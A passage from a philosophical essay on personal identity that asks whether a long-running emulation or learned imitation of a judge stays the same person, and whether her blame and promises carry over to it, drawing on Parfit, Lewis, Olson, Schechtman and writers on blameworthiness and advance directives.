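Bartels and Rips tested whether these ratings were related to people's choices. They asked the first group how much money later would be worth as much to them as a given sum sooner. Students were less patient over intervals in which they expected to change more, with a median correlation of −0.65 between expected change and patience.

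An earlier study by Shane Frederick found almost no such relationship, but he compared different people at the same delay. Bartels and Rips also found little when they used his method. They preferred to compare each person's answers across intervals, partly because people may use a 100-point scale differently. But they acknowledged that almost anything that changes quickly at first and slowly later would probably correlate with patience.

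For stronger evidence, they ran three experiments with stories about people whose lives changed greatly at different times, for example through a religious conversion. Participants preferred these characters to receive benefits before the change and bear burdens after it. The experiments suggest that people expect connectedness to drop with particular events as well as with time. An imitation that spent centuries on moral philosophy might go through something like a conversion, which a model with constant half-lives would leave out.

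All the ratings were predictions by young people, and nobody checked them forty years later. People's sense of being the same person may also be a poor guide to how many links remain. Urminsky and Bartels point out that an 80-year-old may think of herself as the same person she was at ten, despite all the differences. Similarly, a later stage could sincerely feel it was still the judge and yet have very few links to her. In the other direction, people often regard a future self as partly someone else, even over periods without drastic change.

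Harris and colleagues knew of no study of personality stability longer than their own, which covered 63 years. The judge's imitation would run for nearly five times as long, and no data on an individual extend beyond a human lifespan. Anyone who extended these trends to 300 years would have to assume the answer to the most important question, which is whether anything lasts.

### What engineers could preserve

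Engineers could store the judge's memories and keep them intact, which gives an imitation one clear advantage over an ageing human. In the model, this would hold the memory term at 100 percent. With equal weights and no floor under her values, total connectedness after 300 years would be about 39 percent instead of 5 percent.

But her traits and values would fade exactly as before. Perfect memory would raise the total much more than the floor under her values, which raised it only to 17 percent. Yet a later stage could remember every trial in detail and keep only an eighth of what the judge cared about. It might think her fairest rulings were foolish. To decide whether to trust it, people would need to know which links had survived, and they couldn't learn that from the total.

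Engineers would also have to preserve the memories in the right form, because a later stage that only looked up old trials in an archive would be no better off than Parfit's climber. Even in an emulation, the same connections may affect both memory and character, so engineers might struggle to keep one constant while letting the other change. Learned imitators have a related problem, because training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before.

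In principle, engineers could also fix the traits and values in place, or restore them whenever they drifted, which would keep all three terms of the sum high. But the long run was meant to let the judge think further than she could in one lifetime, and an imitation with fixed values could not act on any good reason it found to revise them.

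## Is the imitation ever the person, and does it stay so?

By the end of its 300-year run, the judge's imitation would have an unbroken chain of links back to her but, on the illustrative figures, only about 5 percent of the direct links. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be her then, and about whether it was her on its first day, when it had all her memories. On most of their theories, the answer is the same at both times.

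### Teletransportation and the surviving original

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined travelling by teletransporter. The traveller presses a button, and a machine scans their body, destroys it and sends the data to a distant place, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has all the traveller's beliefs, plans and tastes. Parfit thought being destroyed and replicated was about as good as ordinary survival. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) explain the "about" as a concession to people who feel sentimental about their old bodies, and note that Parfit later dropped the qualification.

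In the Branch-Line Case, the machine makes the replica without destroying the traveller, but it damages his heart, and he will soon die. Meanwhile he can talk to his replica. Parfit thought it clear that they were two people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself and will live for forty years after he is dead. But Parfit denied that the traveller therefore faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. He argued that the replica has the same links to the traveller that it would have had if the machine had destroyed him at once, and that those links are not worth less because the traveller lives a few days longer.

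The judge would usually be in the traveller's position, except that her heart would be healthy. Engineers can train a learned imitator without touching her, and Wyeth's scheme needs her alive so that her emulation can study her. She could therefore talk to her imitation as soon as it started running. One person cannot be two people, so it seems that she and her imitation cannot both be the woman the engineers copied.

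Some philosophers distrust arguments that rely on machines nobody has built. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, ask why a theory of identity that works across realistic life events isn't good enough. Parfit answered a similar complaint from the philosopher W. V. Quine in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), saying that our reactions to imaginary cases reveal what we believe about identity, even where ordinary language gives no guidance. Anyone planning to copy a judge would also need a theory of identity that covers copying.

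### If identity is a further fact

The philosopher Richard Swinburne rejects reductionism and explains identity by saying that each person has a soul. On this kind of view, "is the imitation the judge?" always has a definite answer, even if nobody can discover it. Roderick Chisholm, whom Parfit quotes, similarly thought that when a person divides into two, "Will I be Lefty?" must have a yes or no answer, even if every normal test of identity fails.

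If the judge is still alive, her soul has presumably stayed with her, and the imitation is somebody else, or nobody. If she died in the scanner, her soul might have gone with her memories, but no examination of the imitation could settle whether it did. The answer will be the same after 300 years as on the first day, because having the same soul is not a matter of degree. An imitation with the judge's soul would still be the judge after losing all her memories and convictions.

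Swinburne thought that psychological continuity had no value in itself. Parfit replied that this was too strong even for someone who believed in a further fact, because a person who kept her identity but lost all her continuities could not act, plan or even think. So people who somehow learned that the later stage had the judge's soul would still know nothing about how it would rule.

### If the judge is an animal

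According to animalism, which Eric Olson defends, each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The judge existed before she could form a memory, and she could outlive all her memories in a coma. No computer program is a human organism, so the imitation can never be the judge, however good the scan and whether or not its psychological links to her fade.

The usual objection is about transplants. If surgeons moved the judge's cerebrum, with her memories and character, into another body, most people would say that she had gone with it. Olson has to say that she stayed behind, as an animal without a cerebrum, and that someone else now seems to remember her life. Animalists accept this because denying that the judge is the animal sitting in her chair seems to imply that there are two thinkers in the chair, the judge and the animal.

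An animalist can still value psychology. In *Human Identity and Bioethics*, DeGrazia asks whether we are essentially persons who tell stories about ourselves or essentially animals who treasure the part of life in which we can tell them. An animalist could hope that something of the judge's mind outlasts her, but could not expect the judge herself to outlast her body.

### If a person is the story she lives by

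Marya Schechtman, an American philosopher, gives narrative a larger role in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), where she argued that a person makes herself who she is by understanding her life as an unfolding story. She never puts most of this story into words, but it shapes what she notices, feels and does. She must be able to explain parts of it when someone asks, and the story must fit the basic facts, so a man who tells Napoleon's story as his own does not become Napoleon.

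On the first day, the imitation would live by the judge's life story, and an accurate version of that story would have to include the copying. If the judge is alive, she and the imitation have equally good claims to the part before the copying, and Schechtman's account was not designed to choose between them.

After 300 years, the answer could be yes or no. The later stage might explain its decisions by referring to the judge's trials, as an old woman might explain herself by her youth. Or it might regard the judge's career as part of someone else's life. Losing memories or values would matter to the extent that it changed the story, but a story can remain coherent despite both losses. "I used to insist on hearing both sides, until I saw that it wasted everyone's time" could coherently belong to the story of one life, even though the judge might be horrified to read it.

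### If psychological continuity is enough

The simplest psychological theory is that the judge is whoever is psychologically continuous with her. Two people could be continuous with her at once, so most defenders add that there must be only one such person. A single emulation could therefore be her if she died in the scanner, but not if she survived. Whichever answer was true on the first day stays true later, because the chain of psychological continuity never breaks.

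This makes the imitation's identity depend on what happens to someone else. If a technician forgot to switch on the destructive part of the scanner, the emulation would not be the judge, even though nothing inside it would be different. Parfit saw cases like this as a reason to stop treating identity as what matters.

Defenders also have to say what may cause the continuity. The philosopher John Perry thought a replica would not be the original person, because the continuity of a brain had not produced its memories. In his 1976 paper, Parfit said we could call the replica the original if we wished. He called his disagreement with Perry trivial, since both thought replication was as good as survival.

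Gustafsson thinks the cause matters a great deal. His argument starts with a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a separate body, creating two people, Lefty and Righty. Before the operation, the man had reason to care about both of their futures in the special way that people care about their own. But Lefty has no such reason to care about Righty, who is someone else.

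Lefty and Righty still share most of their beliefs and desires. If shared beliefs were enough to link people, Lefty would be linked to Righty's old age. Requiring the later beliefs to depend on the earlier ones doesn't solve this problem. Lefty might publish a philosophical paper that persuades Righty, years later, to adopt many of Lefty's most basic beliefs. Righty's beliefs would then depend on Lefty's, but Lefty would still have no reason to treat Righty's old age as his own.

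Counting only memories avoids that problem but creates another. Some sleeping pills erase memories of the last half-hour before sleep, so during that time a person who has taken one has no memory links to the person who will wake up. If only memory counted, learning that she had taken the pill should upset her as much as learning that she had taken a fatal poison. Gustafsson concludes that beliefs and desires must also count, but only when a brain that continues to exist carries them. If so, it is unclear whether uploading preserves what matters in survival, even if the emulation is conscious.

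He acknowledges that anyone who insists on the brain must explain why it makes such a difference. A defender of emulation could also say that a scan is very different from a philosophical paper, because it carries over a whole mind at once, including its memories, and nobody has to be persuaded.

### Does a learned imitator have the right kind of cause?

A learned imitator is much closer to Righty reading Lefty's paper. It has the judge's opinions because it was trained on her expression of them. So it is psychologically connected to her if any cause will do, as Parfit held, but not if the cause must be a continuing brain.

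Gustafsson cites a report by the philosopher Jeff McMahan that Parfit did not even require later beliefs to depend on earlier ones. On that view, a program that matched the judge by coincidence would be as connected to her as one trained on her life's work. That is hard to believe, and requiring a reliable cause seems more reasonable. Under that requirement, a learned imitator is linked to the judge only through what her records captured. Its training would fill the gaps with guesses, and nobody could say how strong the link was without knowing which traits were guessed.

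Close resemblance would not settle whether an imitation is the person copied. Karpus and Strasser describe a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Strasser, Dennett and several colleagues made by training GPT-3, an early large language model, on Dennett's writings. Even experts struggled to tell Dennett's own answers to philosophical questions from the program's, and non-philosophers did no better than chance. The results showed that a model could sound like Dennett in short answers on subjects he had written about, but it could do that with almost none of his memories.

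### Parfit's empty question

Parfit thought the question of identity could be as empty for a person as for a club that closes and starts again. In a range of imagined operations, surgeons replace more and more of the judge with parts copied from another person. At one end nothing happens to her, and at the other there is only the other person. It is hard to believe that, somewhere in the middle, replacing one more cell would make the difference between her living and dying.

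He would say that Relation R holds almost completely between the judge and her emulation on its first day, whatever we call the emulation. If she is still alive, it is natural to call the emulation someone else, but she has little reason to mind. After 300 years, we might still describe the emulation the same way, but little of Relation R is left except continuity.

### Methuselah and his many persons

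The American philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological links are what matter, but he wanted to keep the common-sense belief that identity matters too. In his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity", he tried to make the two coincide by changing how we count persons.

Lewis built persons out of *person-stages*, each of which is a person during a brief period. On his definition, which Gilmore quotes in *Homunculi are people too!*, a person is a collection of stages in which every stage is R-related to every other, and which is not part of any larger such collection. The second condition prevents us from counting too many people in an ordinary life. In Gilmore's example, Abraham Lincoln's stages from the 1850s are all R-related to one another, but they are not a person by themselves because they belong to a larger collection, Lincoln's whole life.

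Methuselah, who in the Bible lives to 969, causes trouble for this tidy arrangement. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones, and his opinions and ambitions change as he ages, until hardly anything is left of what he was a century and a half before. Lewis supposed for simplicity that any two of Methuselah's stages are R-related if they are no more than 137 years apart, and unrelated if they are further apart. The definition then has these consequences:

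- The whole life is not a person, because its first and last stages are unrelated.
- A stretch of 100 years is not a person either, because it is part of a longer stretch whose stages are all related.
- Every stretch of exactly 137 years is a person.

One of these persons begins at Methuselah's birth, another a day later, another the day after that. Counting only one per day gives about 304,000, but a person can begin at any instant, so there are infinitely many. They overlap like roads that share a stretch of tarmac. Lewis said that when we count people at a given time, we treat those who share their stage at that time as one, so Methuselah still counts as one person at any given time.

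Connectedness declines smoothly, so any cut-off is arbitrary, and Lewis chose 137 years to make his example definite. No known human has lived that long, so every actual human being counts as just one person. Gustafsson notes that Lewis could also avoid a sharp line by letting personhood come in degrees.

According to Lewis's theory, if the judge survives the scan, there were two persons all along, who shared every stage until that day. One goes home and the other becomes the emulation. Each of them was the judge, so the emulation on its first day is a stage of a person who heard her trials.

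The imitation does not stay the judge. If each person spans 137 years, the last person to include the judge on the day of copying ends in year 137 of the run. The stage in year 300 belongs only to persons who began in year 163 or later, and none of them was ever the judge.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the original connectedness must remain. In the illustrative model of fading links, requiring half gives a span of only 37 years, so most ordinary lives would contain more than one person. Requiring a quarter gives about 110 years, and a tenth about 220. If 5 percent is enough, the span is just over 300 years, and the later stage is still the judge.

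### Parfit's reply

Parfit considered Methuselah the more important case, but he made his main objection with a simpler one, in which a person divides. Lewis would say that two persons, C1 and C2, share their stages before the division. Suppose that C1 dies soon afterwards and C2 lives for many years. The shared stage is R-related to C2's old age. So if the R-relation is what matters in survival, C1 has what matters even though C1 will soon be dead, whereas C1 lacks it if identity is what matters. The two views still give different answers about C1, so Lewis had not reconciled them.

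The same thing happens to Methuselah. The person who lasts from his birth to the age of 137 is, at 100, strongly connected to Methuselah at 200, but that person will no longer exist at 200.

In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis answered that C1 could not have had quite the ordinary desire to survive. Before the division, a single shared stage does the thinking for both persons, so it cannot want something for one and not the other, only for "us". The weak form of the wish to survive is then that at least one of us should survive, and the strong form is that all of us should. Lewis thought the weak wish was the one that counted, and C2's survival satisfies it.

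He supported this with the example of an insurance policy from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who would be content with this policy has the weak wish, because the person who dies in the accident loses everything since the last recording.

The judge's emulation is a policy of almost this kind, but over a long run even the weak wish goes unsatisfied. If a person spans 137 years, everyone who shares the judge's stage on the day of copying is gone by year 137, so none of "us" is left to reach year 300.

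Lewis wanted it to be literally true that Methuselah would be a different person after about a century and a half. Parfit replied in a note that this can be literally true in the qualitative sense while Methuselah remains numerically the same person. Parfit thought he would stop being the same person only if continuity broke, and that a loss of connectedness would not be enough. On this view, Methuselah is one person for all 969 years because continuity unites his whole life, which contains successive selves that are each united by strong connectedness.

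Parfit's description seems better, because it doesn't make the number of persons depend on an arbitrary percentage. On that description, the later stage is the same individual as the imitation on its first day, but we can't infer from this how much of the judge is left in it.

### Which matters more, connectedness or continuity?

Suppose the imitation could endure a miserable century to make later centuries delightful. Whether this trade makes sense depends on which part of Relation R the imitation should care about.

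In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) examines the traditional view that a prudent person has equal concern for all parts of her life. She may give less weight to a distant benefit because it is uncertain, but not merely because it is distant. The usual defence of this view appeals to compensation. A woman who goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain later benefits from her own suffering, whereas people who suffer so that others can be better off do not.

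Compensation requires that the person who bears a burden also receive the benefit, and continuity can make them the same person. Brink therefore argues that continuity, rather than connectedness, should govern concern for one's future. Every part of a continuous life is equally continuous with the present, so fading links give no reason to discount the later parts. On this view, the imitation's miserable century would be worth accepting for the benefits received in return.

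Parfit drew the opposite conclusion from connectedness, arguing that if less of what matters will hold between me and my distant future, it cannot be irrational for me to care less about that future. He accepted that saving for old age is in a person's self-interest, because the idea of self-interest already gives equal weight to every part of a life, but he questioned whether self-interest should have so much authority over what it is rational to do. He also suspected that caring less about one's later selves might be morally questionable, since they have no say in the matter.

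Fear of future pain seems to support Brink's view. An imitation told on its first day that it would be tortured in year 300 would hardly be comforted to learn that 95 percent of its psychological links would be gone by then. Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1970 about a man who learns that he will lose his memories before he is tortured. The man still fears the torture, and the amnesia seems like one more thing to dread.

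Plans and ideals support Parfit's view that connectedness matters, not just continuity. Suppose the judge hopes that her imitation will finish her book on the law of evidence. If it gradually loses all interest in the subject, she gets nothing she hoped for, even if continuity is never broken. Continuity also doesn't distinguish a later stage that keeps 5 percent of its psychological links to her from one that keeps 95 percent, though almost anybody would choose the second. A defender of continuity can reply that people lose many valuable things, such as friendships and skills, without surviving any less. But the defender must then accept that the judge could survive in full and still lose most of what she valued in herself.

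So continuity is the better test of who will feel a future pain. Connectedness is the better test of what will be carried forward, which is mostly what interests someone who makes an imitation to think for 300 years.

### Would a much longer life be worth wanting?

Bioethicists have argued about nearly the same problem in human beings. In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002), Walter Glannon considered the possibility of slowing ageing by manipulating stem cells and telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes. He thought a life much longer than the present norm would be undesirable because it would weaken the connections between past and future states of mind, and so weaken the psychological basis for identity and for concern about one's future self. In *A Response to Walter Glannon*, Harris (2002) summarizes Glannon's central claim as being that a longer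 biological life would not bring an equally long psychological life, and that past a certain point the person's identity could be lost.

John Harris also uses Methuselah to answer this type of objection. Suppose Methuselah has three successive identities, A, B and C, and C cannot remember being A. A can still want to become B, who will remember being A, and B can want to become C for the same reason. A may even look forward to being B partly because B will have a long future to look forward to. If so, a person can rationally want a very long life at every point in it, although no single identity lasts throughout.

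Harris seems right that Glannon's conclusion is too strong. If the judge would have only weak links to herself in 300 years, then at most those distant years are worth little to her now. It doesn't follow that she would be better off without them, let alone without the nearer years, when her links would be strong. But Harris's chain of wants gives A a reason to want B, and only an indirect interest in C. If A cares about a particular cause, the argument doesn't make it likely that C will care about it too.

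Glannon had also urged caution about research into longer lives. Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, called that kind of precaution incoherent and found no persuasive reason for a moratorium. Their objection concerns how to make policy under uncertainty and does not depend on what is true about identity.

The debate only partly applies to the judge's case, because Glannon and Harris were discussing whether a person should want more life for herself. A living judge who makes an imitation still grows old and dies at the usual age. Unless she regards the imitation's future as partly her own, her reason for wanting it to run for centuries has to be the work it would do.

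### Chatbots and slivers of a person

Karpus and Strasser apply Parfit's ideas to digital replicas by treating a person's continued existence as a matter of degree. A replica with all the facts of someone's psychology would extend that person almost completely. A cruder one might extend only a "sliver" of her, a little of what makes her who she is but not enough for her to continue as a person.

Suppose a chatbot acts on the judge's beliefs and preferences without experiencing anything. If psychological connections require consciousness, the chatbot doesn't extend her at all. If consciousness is only one part of being connected, the chatbot could carry a sliver of her. Karpus and Strasser leave open which is true. They add that even an unconscious chatbot could pass slivers of her on to people who talk to it, as a book can to its readers, provided that they sincerely adopt her beliefs and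 get them from her, directly or through the chatbot.

Gustafsson considered this kind of link trivial in the case where Righty reads Lefty's paper. The two positions are compatible, because Karpus and Strasser do not claim that a reader of *Reasons and Persons* becomes Parfit. But on their scale, an emulation that began as nearly the whole judge could end up extending her no more than a devoted former clerk does.

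Learned imitators raise a further doubt about whether there is one continuing mind. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion a chatbot seems to offer is an illusion, because each reply is a separate processing event. One might happen in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, connected only by a written record of the conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character is located in the exchange between the user and the model, each of which is predicting the other. On one theory of mind, the character really has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. It can then persist even when several models take turns producing it.

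If Birch is right, a learned imitator of the judge might not be continuous with itself from one paragraph to the next, let alone with her. Keeling and Street's view could avoid this problem, but the characters they describe depend on a user, and an imitation of the judge that deliberated by itself for centuries would not have one. They also leave open how similar two models must be for a character to survive a switch between them, and engineers would probably want to replace the model many times over a long run.

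### The answers side by side

The table assumes a faithful emulation. A learned imitator does worse wherever the answer depends on psychological links.

| Account | Is the imitation the judge on its first day? | Is the later stage the judge after 300 years? |
|---|---|---|
| Further fact (Swinburne) | Presumably not if she is alive; unknowable if she is dead | Same as on the first day |
| Animalism (Olson) | No | No |
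| Narrative (Schechtman) | Unclear if she is alive; plausibly yes if she is dead | Depends on whether it still lives by her story |
| Psychological continuity, with one successor | No if she is alive; yes if she is dead and a scan is an acceptable cause | Same as on the first day |
| Overlapping persons (Lewis) | Yes, even if she is alive | No, with a span of 137 years |
| Relation R (Parfit) | Not if she is alive, a matter of choice if she is dead; either way, about as good as survival | Same as on the first day, but with little connectedness left |

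## Do the person's promises and responsibilities bind the later stage?

Suppose that, shortly before the copying, the towns along a river asked the judge to work out how they should share its water for generations. She accepted, and promised their council that neither she nor her imitation would decide any claim without hearing both sides. Suppose also that, as a 25-year-old prosecutor, she hid a witness's statement and an innocent man went to prison. On the illustrative figures, the imitation retains about 12 percent of its links to her after 200 subjective years. Does it still owe the towns their hearings, and can anyone blame it for the hidden statement?

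Parfit took up both kinds of question in "Later selves and moral principles" (1973), assuming that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it becomes more plausible to give it less importance, and in extreme cases none. Many people already think this way about family, believing they have special duties to a brother, weaker ones to a cousin, and perhaps none to a very distant relative. If being the same person over time consists of links that can weaken, the duties and deserts that depend on those links might weaken too.

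### Punishing a later self

Parfit considers a convict who has only weak psychological links to himself at the time of his crime. Some reasons for detaining him don't depend on those links. Whether he needs reform or is dangerous depends on what he is like now, and deterrence depends on whether potential criminals care what happens to their later selves.

Parfit suggested that a convict deserves less punishment the weaker his psychological links to the person who committed the crime, and perhaps none if they are very weak. He compared the convict to a sane accomplice, who deserves punishment according to how far he took part. Forgetting the crime would not be enough. Locke thought it was, a view the philosopher Peter Geach called morally repugnant. Parfit thought changes of character were more relevant. A later stage of the imitation that had forgotten the hidden statement, but would happily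 hide another, could not expect much leniency.

Parfit thought the general weakening of psychological links over time was one reason for statutes of limitations, which bar prosecution after a set number of years. He noted that these laws have other grounds too, and lawmakers would have to choose between them for a fast imitation. An imitation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a twenty-year limitation period in about a week. The period should run in subjective time if the law exists because offenders change, but in calendar time if it exists because witnesses die and evidence disappears, in which case a week would be far too short.

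### Does blame run out?

Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, developed a similar idea into a theory of blame. They accept that a wrongdoer will always have been to blame when she acted, but deny that she must therefore remain to blame. Similarly, a woman who swam fast at twenty will always have been a fast swimmer at that age, but she may be a slow one at eighty.

Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon, a ruthless conquistador who drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. At thirty he massacres the inhabitants of an island. By the age of 530 he has gradually become exactly like whichever moral saint the reader most admires. He has no memory of the massacre and none of the distinctive beliefs or desires that led to it, though he is still the same person on the usual biological and psychological accounts. Khoury and Matheson conclude that he is no longer blameworthy,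 because to blame someone is to criticise a flaw in them, and Leon no longer has the flaw. He may still have to compensate the victims if he benefited from the crime, just as people who benefited from slavery may owe compensation even if they never enslaved anyone.

On this account, blame falls as the relevant features of the wrongdoer's psychology disappear. It might fall steadily, or stay level for decades and then drop after a moral epiphany. Charity work doesn't itself reduce blame, but it can be evidence that the person has changed.

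Clarke defends the opposite view in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* He argues that blame is a response to a particular act, so nothing that happens afterwards can make it less fitting. He points out that someone who once committed a particular offence can never truthfully claim to have become innocent of it. A thief who repents, repays her victim and reforms has also given the victim good reasons to forgive her, but forgiving her makes sense only if she is still to blame, so Clarke concludes that reform does not remove the blame. In *Still Guilty*, he defends this permanence even for a wrongdoer who has none of the psychological states that lay behind the misdeed. Hadi Fazeli defends a third position in a dissertation on the subject, arguing that blameworthiness can end during a wrongdoer's life if she receives the harm she deserves, and otherwise continues after her death.

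Clarke's point about forgiveness is a good one, and it is hard to believe that reform makes a thief innocent of the theft. But Leon's victims would learn very little about the man in front of them from knowing that he is guilty in this sense. Clarke is also writing about the person who committed the offence, so his argument applies to the imitation only if the imitation is the same person as the judge.

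David Shoemaker denies that people must be identical to whoever performed an action to be responsible for it. In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), he distinguishes owning an action from being identical to whoever performed it. Suppose five people rob a bank together, each with a different role, such as pointing the gun or driving the car. None of them is identical to the group that robbed the bank, but he thinks each may be fully responsible for the robbery. He also thinks that exact duplicates of a person could own what she did before the duplication.

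For Shoemaker, an action remains someone's own if the values and concerns that produced it survive. A person could lose most of her psychology after a blow to the head and still own an earlier act, because the few values behind it remained. She could also change gradually, with no break in continuity, and no longer own the act because those values had gone.

If the judge at fifty was still as ruthless as she had been as a young prosecutor, then on the first day both she and the imitation would be responsible for hiding the statement. If she had outgrown her ruthlessness, neither would be. After 200 years, the total of 12 percent is little help in deciding whether the imitation is responsible. A later stage that had kept the ruthlessness but lost nearly everything else would be more clearly responsible than one that had lost only the ruthlessness.

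### Promises from a changing person, and to one

Both the person who makes a promise and the person who receives it can change. If the maker is now only weakly connected to who she was when she promised, Parfit's assumption supports the view that the promise no longer binds her. He observed that some people already think only short-term promises carry moral weight.

Changes in the person who received the promise are easier to deal with. Parfit reworded the promise as "I shall help you, and all your later selves." I can promise you that I will help someone else, so I can also promise to help the person you become. But "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" is open to the objection that I can bind only my present self, just as I cannot make promises on my neighbour's behalf. The judge's promise about her imitation has the same weakness. She could promise hearings to every future council,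 but it is less clear that she could promise them on behalf of a mind 200 years removed from her own.

Parfit said that his view of identity makes such claims more plausible but does not entail them. If it makes sense to think that people inherit their parents' commitments, later selves could inherit commitments too, however weak their links to earlier selves. He also suspected that reductionism threatens promises less than it threatens desert, since promising is a human convention and may depend less on deep facts about persons.

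The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another worry, from Bernard Williams, that promises are all or nothing while links between selves come in degrees. It is hard to say what keeping 12 percent of a promise to hear both sides would involve. One could coherently answer that the whole promise remains but carries less weight, so a smaller reason is enough to justify breaking it. But that would give the towns little comfort, because they asked for the promise in case the later stage came to think it had good reasons to skip the hearings.

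### One agent over time

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 that having to act unifies a person. An agent cannot exist only in the present, because almost anything she does is part of something that continues into the future. Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that this sort of reply can accept that no deep metaphysical fact unites a life, because the unity comes from the practical standpoint that anyone must take to decide what to do.

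The mandate illustrates her point, because no momentary self could share out a river for future generations. In year 200 the imitation may be weighing evidence it began to collect in year 150. It would be odd for it to rely on that work while treating the commitments that came with it as someone else's.

But this supports holding the imitation to its own promises more than to the judge's. Once the imitation is running alongside the judge, they are two agents who could decide the same claim differently. The towns would therefore be wise to have the imitation accept the mandate for itself on its first day, and they could ask it to renew that promise every year. In the illustrative model with equal weights, the imitation keeps about 97 percent of its links over one year, so its latest promise would always come from a closely connected earlier self. However, the imitation could refuse to renew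 the promise.

### The Russian and his wife

In Parfit's best-known example of a commitment across changing selves, a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self.

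She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

Normally that would release the wife, because the person who received a promise can waive it. An exception is when something clouds his judgement, as when a smoker who asked friends to keep cigarettes from him begs for one, but Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly. The wife can then believe that she is still bound only if, in some sense, he is not the man she made the promise to. She may feel that she has obligations to two people, and that agreeing would betray the young man she married. On this way of thinking nobody can ever release her, because her husband would want to do so only after losing his ideals, and by then the self who received her promise would be gone. Parfit compares her promise to one made to a man, now dead, to help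 his children.

It is easy to side with the wife in Parfit's story, perhaps partly because readers sympathise with the peasants. If a young landowner instead made his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and then became a socialist at fifty, the same reasoning would bind her just as strongly, yet many people would want her to give in. Parfit's example explains how someone can be loyal to an earlier self, but it doesn't show that the earlier self should prevail.

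### Who could release the imitation?

In year 200 the judge's imitation asks the council to drop the requirement to hear both sides, which it now considers a waste of time. The promise was made to the towns, so the council can release the imitation from it, but neither the imitation nor the judge can. This holds whether the imitation made the promise or inherited it. The imitation runs at 1,000 times human speed, so its 200 years have taken only 73 days, and the same councillors are probably still in office.

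If the imitation ran at human speed, those councillors would be long dead, and the wording of the promise would matter. A promise to the council and its successors belongs to the present council, which may waive it. If the judge made the promise to the original councillors personally, for the benefit of their descendants, perhaps no one can waive it.

The judge could also have copied the Russian's arrangement. Suppose the imitation needs a custodian's consent to change its procedures, and the custodian has promised the judge that he will refuse. Unlike the Russian's wife, who had no one left to consult, the custodian can call the judge, who is 73 days older and has hardly changed. If the imitation's reasons persuade her, she can release him from his promise, though the towns would still have to agree for themselves. If she has died, he is in much the same position as the wife.

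This arrangement avoids the weak side of Parfit's asymmetry. The judge may be unable to bind her later stage, but she can accept a promise from the custodian, who remains closely connected to his earlier self who made it. So the restriction works even if the judge's later stage owes the towns nothing.

The restriction would achieve less than the Russian's document, though, because the land can be transferred without the middle-aged husband's cooperation, whereas a fair hearing depends on the person conducting it. The custodian could stop the imitation from issuing a decision until both sides had spoken, but could not make it listen. The restriction would also hinder the later stage if it had discovered a fairer procedure.

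The towns' best argument may be that the imitation has authority over the river only because of the mandate, so it cannot keep the authority and discard the conditions, just as an heir cannot accept an estate and refuse its debts. This argument does not depend on whether the imitation is still the person copied. The imitation could resign, but that would give it little freedom if the engineers then switched it off.

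### Advance directives and changed patients

Families and doctors already have to weigh a person's earlier wishes against those of a much-changed later stage. In an *advance directive*, a competent person writes down how she wants others to treat her if she loses the ability to decide. Philosophers disagree about how much these wishes should count once she has dementia and no longer seems to hold them.

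In a 2024 article in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, Andrew Franklin-Hall discusses the case of Mr O'Connor, which he takes from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska. O'Connor was deeply religious and thought it unacceptable to withhold lifesaving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease has damaged his capacity for complex reasoning, and most of his religious beliefs have faded. He is now grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die.

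Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, holds that a patient's interests depend on his present capacities, so O'Connor's old convictions don't affect those interests if he can no longer care about such things. Ronald Dworkin thought people also have "critical interests" in living by their own idea of a good life. If O'Connor no longer has a coherent view of his life as a whole, Dworkin would go by the view he used to have. Jaworska would follow O'Connor's present outlook as long as he can still value or care about anything.

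Franklin-Hall thinks Dworkin and Jaworska are wrong to give all the authority to one period of the patient's life. For each value, he asks whether the patient can still understand and appreciate why he held it. If the patient can, and no longer holds it, he has revised it, even if he only let it fade while he was busy with other things. If he can't, the disease took the value away without his changing his mind, and it still counts towards what is good for him, alongside whatever he cares about now. Memory is not essential, so an accident victim who has forgotten her past is still answerable for what she now believes if she can weigh the reasons behind her old values.

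By this test, a later stage has revised the judge's view if it can explain the case for hearing both sides but rejects it. Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska would also go by its present values, since it is not impaired. But if a software fault, or training that overwrote earlier learning, has left it unable to see why anyone would want a hearing, then by Franklin-Hall's reasoning the old value would still carry weight. Such a loss could happen as easily in the second year as in the two-hundredth.

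The comparison is limited because these philosophers mainly ask what is good for the patient. Franklin-Hall explicitly sets aside the interests of other people. Even if the later stage would be better off without the hearings, the towns would still have a promise they had not waived.

Franklin-Hall suggests weighing a patient's past and present concerns together by imagining her as she was just before her illness, looking with sympathy at her present situation. A family can only guess what she would say, but the council could ask the judge herself. If she had died, it could have the engineers start a new emulation from the original scan and ask that emulation instead.

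## Does trust in the person carry over to the later stage?

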